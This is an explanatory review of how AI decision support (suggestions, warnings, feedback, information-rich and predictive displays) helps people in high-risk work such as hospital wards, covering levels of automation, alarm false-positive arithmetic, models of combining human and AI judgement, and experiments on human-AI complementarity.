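# How AI can support human decisions in high-risk work: suggestions, warnings, feedback, information-abundant displays and predictive displays

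## Five ways AI can support a person who decides

AI decision support is software that helps a person make a decision and leaves the decision with that person. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which an algorithm has marked a shadow, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, or a driver hears a chime when the car drifts out of its lane. The radiologist, judge or driver is the decision-maker and answers for the result. Engineers built such support for cockpits and power stations decades before machine learning became common, so part of the research concerns automation that does not learn from data. Applying the findings of that research to present-day AI takes some care.

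AI can suggest an answer, warn of danger, give feedback on what the person has done, display a large amount of information, or show what is likely to happen next. People often confuse these five main forms of support, partly because one product may provide several at once. Following a single patient through all five makes the differences easier to see.

### One patient under five designs

The patient in this example is an invented 68-year-old woman on a surgical ward, two days after a bowel operation. Between noon and 6 p.m., her breathing rate rises from 16 to 24 breaths a minute and her pulse from 82 to 112, while her systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two figures) falls from 128 to 104. She may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, or she may be bleeding internally, and the two need different treatments. One nurse looks after her and seven other patients, and one junior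 doctor covers the ward.

A suggestion is an answer or action that the system proposes and that the decision-maker may accept, change or reject. For example, a doctor opens a patient's record and reads that sepsis is probable and that the next steps are blood cultures and antibiotics. The software may offer its answer unasked or wait for a request. The doctor still has to judge whether the answer is right, which takes much of the knowledge needed to reach it unaided. For instance, the doctor may need to check whether the algorithm had the latest blood count, which might point to a bleed. If no suggestion appears, the algorithm may have found nothing, lacked data or never run.

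A warning (also called an alert or alarm) is a signal that the system starts by itself when it estimates that danger has passed a set threshold. At ten past five, for example, the nurse's phone buzzes because the patient's estimated risk of death or transfer to intensive care has passed 10%. The nurse now knows which patient to check, but not what is wrong, whether the estimate is sound or whom to call. Silence matters more here than in the other designs, because a warning system is silent most of the time and staff come to read the silence as good news. But the phone is as silent at a risk of 9.5% as at 0.1%, and it may also be silent when a sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. Lowering the threshold would catch more patients but also cause more false alarms, and how many more depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

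Informative feedback shows the effect or quality of something the person has done, or the resulting state of the system. After the nurse gives 250 millilitres of fluid, the screen marks the infusion on the chart and shows that the blood pressure rose to 112 and then fell back to 103 within forty minutes. Feedback can also come much later, as when the doctor receives a monthly summary of how soon each patient with sepsis got antibiotics. The person starts the exchange by acting and must then explain the result. A blood pressure that rises with fluid and falls again fits both bleeding and sepsis. If nothing appears after an action, either the system failed to register it or the action had no measurable effect, and a good design shows which. A nurse who has not yet noticed the patient, and so has not acted, gets no feedback.

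An information-abundant display shows much relevant data at once, arranged so that the person can see relations and draw conclusions, without proposing an answer. The doctor sees two days of breathing, pulse, pressure, temperature, urine output, blood results and drug doses on one time axis. The doctor has to look at the display and make all the inferences, such as that the pulse began to climb before the temperature did, or that nobody has repeated the blood count since morning. A missing measurement shows up as a gap in a line, whereas the silent phone would not reveal it. But the display doesn't alert anyone, so it is no help between noon and six if no one opens it during those hours.

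A predictive display shows the estimated future state of a process, vehicle or patient. Here the blood pressure curve continues past the present as a dashed line inside a widening band, and reaches 90 by nine in the evening if treatment stays the same. Some designs would let the doctor enter a litre of fluid and see how the line changes. The doctor again starts by looking at the display, and has to work out the cause, the remedy and how far to trust the forecast. A dashed line that wrongly stays flat can reassure the doctor as falsely as an alarm that fails to sound, though the doctor can at least see when the line is missing.

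Real products mix these designs. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review, sorts the tools it covers into alerts and reminders, displays of relevant information, and expert systems, which propose a diagnosis or treatment. Several tools combined two of these functions, and clinicians mostly still made the final decision. A dashboard with a risk score that turns red, for example, is both a display and a warning. When a trial finds that such a tool helped, it may be hard to tell which part made the difference.

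### Levels and stages of automation

Older classifications start from a different question, namely how much of the job the machine takes over. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled vehicles and arms for underwater search and recovery. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints their ten levels in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In slightly simplified form they run:

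1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts alone.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It proposes one.
5. It carries out its proposal if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears of it.
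10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Suggestions are at levels 2 to 4, or at level 5 if the doctor can approve an order with one click. The other four patterns have no level of their own. The scale covers only offers of a decision, so a ward with excellent displays would get the same level as a ward with paper charts. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

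In the same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In *Algorithms in the court*, a survey about the fairness of automating parts of a judge's work, the lowest level of automation for acquiring information has the computer gather material, display it and offer filters. At the highest level, the computer filters and ranks the material but shows the judge none of it, so the judge has lost access to it before anyone proposes a verdict. Similarly, a display is no longer information-abundant if the software hides too much.

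Hospital researchers use the stages too. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (2026) reviews AI for checking what drugs a patient really takes, and matches the first three stages to compiling the drug history, finding discrepancies, and deciding what to do about them. The five patterns fit the stages as follows.

| Pattern | What the system does | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
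| Information-abundant display | Acquires and arranges information | Analysing, choosing, acting |
| Predictive display | Acquires information and analyses it by projecting it forward | Finding the cause, choosing, acting |
| Warning | Acquires information and analyses it by comparing a risk with a threshold | Finding the cause, choosing, acting |
| Suggestion | Acquires, analyses and proposes a choice | Checking the proposal, acting |
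| Informative feedback | Acquires and analyses the results of the person's action | Explaining the result, choosing what to do next |

The five ways don't fit the model exactly. Feedback comes after the fourth stage and leads back to the first, while the model describes a single pass from information to action. Suggestions can belong to different stages, because a suggested diagnosis is arguably still part of analysis, while a suggested drug is plainly a choice. Some newer classifications are even coarser. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025) separates autonomy, assistance and augmentation, and its "assistance" covers clues, diagnoses and recommendations alike, even though a clue leaves a doctor with much more thinking to do than a recommendation does.

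Some experimental evidence suggests that the effect of automation depends on which stage of a decision it supports. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, volunteers worked on a simulated control task with different parts automated. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options reduced workload and improved people's understanding of the situation, but raised performance only slightly.

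It is doubtful how far such results apply outside the laboratory. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of this type may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions frustratingly diverge from real-life observations. The stages are a good vocabulary for comparing designs but a much weaker basis for predicting which design will work.

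### Whether more automation means less control

The ten levels form a single line, so that every step towards automation is a step away from human control. Shneiderman rejects this. He draws two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that a good design can be high on both. His most useful example is the pump that gives pain relief after surgery:

- With little automation and little control, a drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine.
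- With more automation but little control, a machine sets the doses from body sensors, which cannot measure the pain that the patient feels.
- With high control and little automation, the patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock blocks further doses for six to ten minutes and caps the total over a few hours.
- With both high, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software fits the dose to the patient and the disease, the pump explains its limits, and a control centre watches over hundreds of pumps.

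He also lists interface principles meant to enable such designs. Interfaces should be consistent, so that people can form, express and revise their intentions. They should keep the objects and actions of interest continuously in view, and actions should be rapid, incremental and reversible. Informative feedback should acknowledge each action, progress indicators should show how far a process has got, and a report should confirm when it is complete. A thermostat follows most of these principles. It shows the room temperature and the setting, and the resident can hear from the boiler's click that a change has registered. None of the principles requires the system to suggest an answer. Actions are harder to reverse in high-risk work than at home, since a nurse can stop an infusion but cannot take back the dose already given.

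He bases his case for information-abundant displays on human responsibility. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that people must be able to anticipate what their tools will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcome. Data in graphical form let an analyst notice errors, gaps and odd cases, while a learning algorithm may miss hidden biases or the absence of an expected pattern. He recommends an overview first, then zooming and filtering, then details on demand, and he cites patient-monitoring displays and the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers as models. He even suggests that a good visual control panel can remove the need to explain an algorithm's output. These are reasons to expect that displays help, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

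Shneiderman makes exceptions where there is no time for a person to act. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have to work on their own, so they need very careful design, long testing and monitoring in use. He also warns that designers can automate too much or leave people too free. The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the manual did not mention, is an example of too much automation. To limit pilots' freedom, aircraft have a lock that prevents them from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. The ward patient's condition changes over hours, which leaves ample time for a person to decide.

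The opposing view is that more automation reduces human control, even if the diagram allows high levels of both. The pain pump can serve as evidence for this view. In the trigger design, the patient controls the timing and size of the dose within limits, but in the most advanced design, software chooses the size. The patient may well be better off, but no longer makes that part of the decision. Google's design guidebook, which Shneiderman cites as an example of the thinking he wants to change, also describes a balance that designers must strike between automation and user control.

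Another, less formal kind of control depends on attention and skill. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a handbook chapter sympathetic to Shneiderman's approach, Xu (2026) lists reduced situational awareness and the decay of manual skills among the known effects of autonomous systems. Shneiderman counts lost skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the unsolved problems. A doctor with full authority to overrule a sepsis algorithm can still lose, over some years, the ability to tell when to do it.

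Both sides have a point, and the evidence offered makes the matter hard to settle. Shneiderman's positive examples are mostly lifts, cameras, ovens and other devices for tasks that engineers understand well, and he places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier. He also says that nobody has yet developed objective measures of control and automation. Without them, nobody can check whether a design is high on both. A favourable *Book Review* (2022) of his later book on the subject, by HFES, the human factors society, suggests that it could have drawn on more of the field's recent research. The two-axis picture seems most useful as a goal for designers, because it encourages them to look for the parts of a decision that a person can keep.

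### What researchers have mostly tested

Research has covered the five patterns unevenly. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024) searched five databases for experiments on AI-assisted decisions from 2013 to June 2023. They kept 105 of the 3,770 search results and broke these studies down into 131 interaction sequences, meaning the order in which the person and the AI contribute.

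In 67 of the 131 sequences, just over half, the AI's answer appeared together with the problem. In 28, the person made a first judgement alone and then saw the answer. In only 16, the AI gave indirect information that did not itself solve the task, such as a risk category for diabetes in pregnancy that a clinician then had to interpret. People had to request help in 25 sequences. The remaining types were rare. People could adjust the AI's inputs or output in nine sequences, one side could delegate the decision in nine, and six were built around a dialogue. The figures add up to more than 131 because a sequence could count under more than one heading.

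Of the five patterns, most of these experiments tested suggestions. Displays and forecasts fit mainly among the 16 indirect cases, and warnings and feedback to the person have no category. Gomez and colleagues note that most studies proceed by turns, although continuous interaction would be more realistic, and a warning system has to watch continuously. Part of the imbalance comes from the search, which required terms for AI and for interaction design and so would miss much of the older work on alarms and cockpit displays. Still, someone who reads only the recent literature on "human-AI decision-making" will learn a lot about how people respond to suggestions and rather little about the other four patterns.

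The participants and tasks also limit what we can learn from these studies about high-risk work. Of the 108 decision tasks, 26 were in healthcare, but 60 used non-experts, and in 39 studies the researchers simulated the AI. The timing of the AI's answer also matters, because an answer shown at the start may anchor a person's judgement, and one shown later may come too late to change it.

Suggestions and warnings can both lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system gave no sign of it. On the ward, the doctor might treat the patient for sepsis because the system suggested it, when she is actually bleeding. Or the nurse might walk past her because the phone has not buzzed. An experiment that shows the system's answer for every case can detect the doctor's mistake, but detecting the nurse's requires long periods without warnings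 and a few dangers that the system misses.

Complementarity means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Xu presents such gains as a central promise of human-AI collaboration, while insisting that people keep the final authority. Suppose that a hundred patients are getting worse, and that the nurse alone would spot 70 of them and the algorithm alone 80, with the same number of false alarms. If the two together spot 76, the AI has helped the nurse, but the hospital would have found more of these patients by relying on the algorithm. To achieve complementarity, the two together would have to spot more than 80. There may be good reasons other than accuracy on this test to keep the nurse in charge at 76, such as responsibility or the chance that the algorithm fails on an unusual patient.

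Finally, studies measure success differently. A process measure records what the decision-maker did, such as reaching the correct diagnosis or ordering antibiotics within an hour. An outcome records what happened to the people affected, such as death or recovery. Giving antibiotics sooner may not reduce deaths, for instance if many of the patients who get them sooner have no infection. Gomez and colleagues point out that most experiments end once the participant has decided, so they can record process measures at best. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers in these industries rely most on users' own perceptions, trust and attitudes. A study that measured only these could show that a nurse trusted an alarm, but not whether the nurse called the doctor or the patient lived.

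## What theory predicts about advice and alarms

Part of how a person and a warning system interact follows from arithmetic, regardless of the software or the person. Suggestions are harder to analyse because their effect depends on how the person combines them with other knowledge.

### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

Designers usually describe a warning system by its sensitivity, the share of real dangers it catches, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases in which it warns anyway. But a nurse who receives a warning needs to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are right, measures this, and it depends heavily on how common the danger is.

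Take 1,000 ward patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, and a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. It warns about 16 of the 20 patients in danger and about 98 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 warnings are right, or about 14%. In general, if p is the share of patients in danger, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then:

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

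If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate, the same system would give 160 true warnings and 80 false ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be right even though the software was no better.

A warning that is wrong six times out of seven still carries information. The patient's estimated risk of deteriorating rises from 2% to 14% after a warning and falls to about 0.5% without one, since 4 of the 886 patients without a warning deteriorate. Whether a 14% risk justifies checking on the patient depends on what else the nurse has to do.

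The problem is worse on the road. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* points out that collisions are so rare that even a system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in 10,000 would end in a crash, and the system sounds an alarm in 99% of those situations and 1% of the rest. About one alarm in a hundred would then be correct.

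Better sensors or algorithms can improve both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, whereas moving the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this tradeoff, treats the system as giving every case a score. Dangerous cases score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold misses some dangerous cases or flags some harmless ones. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the ward system would perform roughly as follows at three thresholds.

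| False alarm rate | Deteriorating patients caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (low threshold) | 19 | 294 | 6% |
| 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% (high threshold) | 8 | 10 | about 45% |

The best row depends on how much worse it is to miss a dying patient than to disturb a nurse for nothing.

Signal detection theory is useful because the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. They also note that it normally sorts every case into signal or noise. Ward patients don't divide so neatly. A patient who needed extra fluid and then recovered was in some danger, and whether a warning about that patient counts as true or false depends on where the researchers drew the line between signal and noise.

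### A person and an alarm in series

In practice, a person checks each warning before anyone acts on it, so the result depends on both the alarm and the person. Suppose the nurse examines every patient the phone warns about, recognises 90% of those who are really getting worse and correctly dismisses 80% of the others. With the 10% false alarm rate, the nurse then calls the doctor about 14 patients in danger and 20 who are fine. About 42% of these calls are right, compared with 14% of the phone's warnings. However, the nurse also wrongly dismisses one or two patients in danger, so the nurse and the alarm together catch fewer than the alarm would alone.

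Now suppose the nurse has time for only 120 examinations. At the middle threshold, this is enough to check all 114 warnings. At the low threshold there are 313 warnings, so the nurse can check fewer than four in ten, and the nurse and alarm together catch six or seven of the 20 patients in danger. Lowering the threshold from middle to low therefore makes the ward less safe, even though it makes the alarm more sensitive. At the high threshold the nurse has plenty of time, but the alarm detects only eight of the patients in danger.

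In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyze this kind of interaction for flight decks, power plants and automated factories. They treat the person and the alarm as two monitors watching noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods show that this threshold is generally not the best one for the pair, and that designers can gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload when they set it. The correlation also matters, because a nurse who checks a warning against the same pulse sensor will repeat its errors, while one who examines the patient may catch them.

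Researchers disagree about how strongly this supports high thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, say Sorkin and Woods's analysis implies that a person with an alarm outperforms the person alone only if false alarms are fairly rare. They also distinguish compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. But an alarm that seldom misses anything lets a pilot stop watching the traffic display and concentrate on flying.

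In experiments that Wickens and Colcombe published in 2007, student pilots kept a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert that was right 75% of the time warned of approaching aircraft. One version of the alert produced as many misses as false alarms, and another produced four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the second version, but their accuracy and tracking were both better with it. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some excess of false alarms is justified.

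However, more than half the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflicting course. Even in the version prone to false alarms, 42 of 58 two-level alerts (72%) were right, compared with 14% on the ward. The result therefore can't show that a low threshold is safe where danger is rare and staff have months to grow tired of the alarm. The experiments also tested a proposed remedy, an alarm with a middle level for uncertain cases, but it had no overall advantage over a simple one.

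### What a suggestion adds to what the person knows

A doctor who receives a suggestion from an AI has to combine it with the patient's history, the examination and the test results. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this step. In the model, H is everything the person knows about the case, A is the AI's output, and "loss" is how bad a wrong decision is.

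They define v(S), the value of any information S, as the reduction in expected loss that S would bring to someone who used it perfectly, compared with the best decision made without it. The value of the AI's output to a person who already knows H is then:

v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Testing an AI alone measures v(A), but a hospital that wants to help its doctors should care about v(A|H). When the AI reads the same X-ray as an expert and finds the same things, v(A|H) is close to zero. It can be much larger than v(A) when neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's is enough to act on alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance, which can be high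 enough to treat.

All this assumes perfect use. For a real person, the model subtracts a penalty:

gain from the AI = v(A|H) − loss from using the AI's output badly

If the penalty is larger than the value of the new information, the gain is negative and the person would have done better without the AI, even though its output was informative. The penalty is zero for a perfect user, who can always ignore redundant information. In this model, therefore, harm always comes from the way people use the AI's output.

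### Counting the same evidence twice

The bad use that Amin and colleagues study is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A scan then shows a shadow that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. The doctor will treat only above 90%, so the right decision is to wait or order another test.

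An AI now reads the same scan and reports the same finding. This adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 80%. But a doctor who treats the report as an independent second opinion multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1 (94%), and starts treatment.

A 90% threshold means that treating a healthy patient does nine times as much harm as treating a sick one does good. Of 100 such patients, 80 are sick and 20 are healthy, so treating them all brings 80 units of benefit and 180 units of harm. Here v(A|H) is zero, and the penalty accounts for the whole effect.

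If the AI had instead read an independent blood test of the same strength, 94% would have been correct and treatment would have been right. The doctor's arithmetic is the same in both cases. To know whether it is valid, the doctor has to know what evidence the AI used, which a percentage alone does not show.

### From impairment to automation

The model measures overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It compares the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and a person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap. Impairment means that the person does worse with the AI than alone, and augmentation means that the person does better. The regime is called complementarity when the person using the AI does best of the three, and automation when the AI alone does best.

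The regime depends on the overlap and on the AI's precision, a measure of how closely its estimates cluster around the truth. The table applies the formulas assuming that general background knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence about the case. The figures give the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
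|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, most of what the AI contributes is new, so even a weak AI helps. In the middle range, a weak AI adds so little that the harm from double counting exceeds the benefit, and a hospital would do better to withhold the suggestions until the AI improves. At high overlap, the pair is never the best option, however much the AI improves.

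In every row, the AI alone eventually performs best. As the AI improves, it gathers more of the available evidence, including more of what the person knows. The person then has less to add but still counts the shared evidence twice, and eventually adds more error than information. Amin and colleagues show that if the AI draws at random from a fixed pool of sources, the share of its evidence that is new to the person stays about the same as it improves. New sensors or new kinds of record could change that share.

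This prediction assumes that the AI improves while people keep using it in the same way. A person who perfectly combined their own information with the AI's would never do worse than the AI alone, so training or a clearer interface could delay the point at which the AI does better alone than with a person. If the two sets of information didn't overlap, the person couldn't count anything twice, and that point would never come.

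### How well the assumptions hold

The model's decision-maker knows exactly how accurate both sources are, gives the AI full weight, ignores the overlap completely and never changes. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, tested some of these assumptions. Its model covers yes-or-no decisions and allows people to give the AI too little weight and to be partly aware of the overlap. The team fitted it to data from online workers who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

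The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The AI's help still raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o the workers reached 85%, but the model alone would have reached 88%, which puts this pairing in the automation regime. With Llama, the pair and the AI alone were about equal. The data were inconsistent with the workers ignoring the overlap completely, but the estimates don't settle how much of it they noticed.

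Low trust offers some protection, because a person who gives the AI little weight also does little double counting. In the yes-or-no version, a weak AI can start to do harm only when the overlap exceeds one minus half the weight the person gives it. At full weight the limit is 50%, as before. At the weight Kong and colleagues measured, the limit is about 86%, and they estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. So the experiment confirms that the AI's strength and people's trust matter, but it hardly tests the double counting that drives the original model. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan would be a much harder test. The yes-or-no version also leaves some room for complementarity until the overlap is total, so the bottom row of the table seems to depend on details of the first model.

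The weakest assumption is probably that behaviour stays fixed. Amin and colleagues leave learning over repeated use to future work. Doctors who find out which cases the AI gets wrong will use it better, but those who stop examining patients closely because an answer is already on the screen will bring less evidence of their own, so automation will look better sooner.

### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

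If a hospital tried to avoid these human errors with a fixed rule for combining the two opinions, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident, the result could be less accurate than either opinion alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that the person and the AI are both calibrated, so that among the cases to which either gives a 70% chance of disease, 70% have it. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two, whatever the setting. The only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain.

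A small example shows how calibrated opinions can combine badly. A doctor and an AI each rate 100 patients at either an 80% or a 40% chance of disease:

- For 40 patients both give 80%, and all 40 are ill.
- For 40 patients both give 40%, and 20 are ill.
- For 10 patients the doctor gives 80% and the AI 40%, and none is ill.
- For 10 patients the AI gives 80% and the doctor 40%, and none is ill.

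Both parties are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would classify 70 patients correctly. Averaging their estimates gives a 60% chance of disease whenever they disagree, so this rule declares those 20 patients ill when they are healthy, and gets only 60 right. Following the more confident party gives the same result. But someone with records of past cases would notice that disagreement always means no disease, and would get 80 right.

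The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so averaging may well work in many hospitals. It also covers only fixed rules that use just the two probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. One is for the opinions to be independent, which is what makes a majority of jurors more accurate than a single juror, but nobody can ensure this when a doctor and an AI study the same patient. The other is to learn from data how the doctor and the AI behave together. Their exception for certainty also suggests a modest division of labour, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Being 95% confident would not be enough to step in, because that confidence may no longer be justified once the other party disagrees.

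### When complementarity is possible

Complementarity requires the two parties to be good at different cases. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises an earlier result that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if neither party's error rate varies between types.

The different strengths of a person and an AI help only if someone can tell which of them is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, the final decision matches their shared opinion. Complementarity then occurs if and only if each is right in more than half of the disagreements where the final decision follows their opinion.

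They checked this against seven sets of clinical data, five of them with a simulated AI, and found complementarity in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. For example, radiologists reading knee scans scored 76% alone and 77% with an AI that scored 80% on its own. The radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and the AI had been right in 238 of those 440.

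In all four failures, clinicians used the AI too little. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians kept a wrong answer against correct advice more than five times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. This doesn't seem to fit the "dominance trap" the researchers themselves describe, in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

Telling who is right is even harder if nobody knows how good the AI is at the task, as often happens with a new model or a new use. Any new information in the AI's output is useful if its quality is known. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that when the quality is unknown, a person can still be sure of gaining if the AI's output tracks the truth at least somewhat and its errors do not tend to coincide with the person's. If the errors do tend to coincide, a guaranteed gain requires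 a better AI or a less accurate person. In the paper's comparison of forecasts by people and GPT-5 models, the correlation between their errors was 0.96 for questions about future events and 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. Prompts that asked the model to think differently made the correlation negative in only one case. These results come from forecasting rather than diagnosis, but they give some reason to doubt that a general-purpose model will make different mistakes from its users by default.

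### What follows for displays that give no answer

None of these models directly describes an information-abundant display, but parts of them apply. A perfect user could decide at least as well from a patient's full data as from any answer that software computes from them. Real doctors are not perfect users, and an AI may have learned from thousands of earlier patients what a certain pattern means, which a display of this patient's blood pressure doesn't show. Showing evidence therefore keeps more information available but leaves the doctor more work, and it isn't possible to tell from theory alone which matters more.

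Displays have an advantage against correlation neglect because the doctor can see where each piece of evidence comes from. Amin and colleagues recommend interfaces that separate what is new to the person from what is redundant. Campagner and colleagues suggest that the AI show where it is uncertain, or offer alternative hypotheses, instead of giving only a label. One result from Kong and colleagues hints that such detail helps. They simulated a rule that used only the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers, who could read the AI's response and judge its reasoning. With GPT-4o, though, it did 2.6 points better.

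A display can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Many ward screens show pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure beside a risk score that the software calculates from the same three measurements. A doctor who sees a fast pulse and a high score may take them as two reasons for concern when there is only one. It would help to list the measurements used in the score and to show what the score adds to them.

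## Laboratory experiments on suggestions

Researchers can use theory to work out when a suggestion could help, but they need experiments to find out how people use it. In the usual design, either each person judges cases both with and without the AI's suggestions, or people are randomly split into two groups and only one group sees the suggestions. The researchers know the right answers, so they can score the people alone, the people with AI and, ideally, the AI alone. They often make some suggestions wrong on purpose, because a good AI may make too few mistakes in a short session to show how people respond to them.

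*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports an experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion.

| Participant's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 1,131 | 109 |
| Right before, wrong after | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong before, right after | 200 | 19 |
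| Wrong before and after | 281 | 264 |

When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right gave up their answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%), an error known as automation bias. But when the AI was right, participants who had been wrong stayed wrong in 281 of 481 cases (58%). Participants' accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, while always following the AI would have given 77.5%. Participants too often followed bad advice and also rejected good advice, and reducing one of these errors can easily increase the other.

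### The pair against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of such experiments from before the spread of chatbots. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that all measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which makes different tasks comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

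| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

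People did better with AI than without it, with an effect size of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so there was no complementarity overall. The combination did worse by this measure on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, than on creation tasks such as writing. Most high-risk work in hospitals and courts is closer to decision tasks. The apparent gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

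The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did different tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are least able to check an AI's suggestions when the AI is better at the task than they are.

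Results varied so much between experiments that these averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pair, because in a small experiment whichever of the person or the AI scores higher alone has probably had some luck. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average effect was +0.22, with a very wide margin of error.

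In October 2026 the same team published a second analysis, covering only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. The agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to −0.20.

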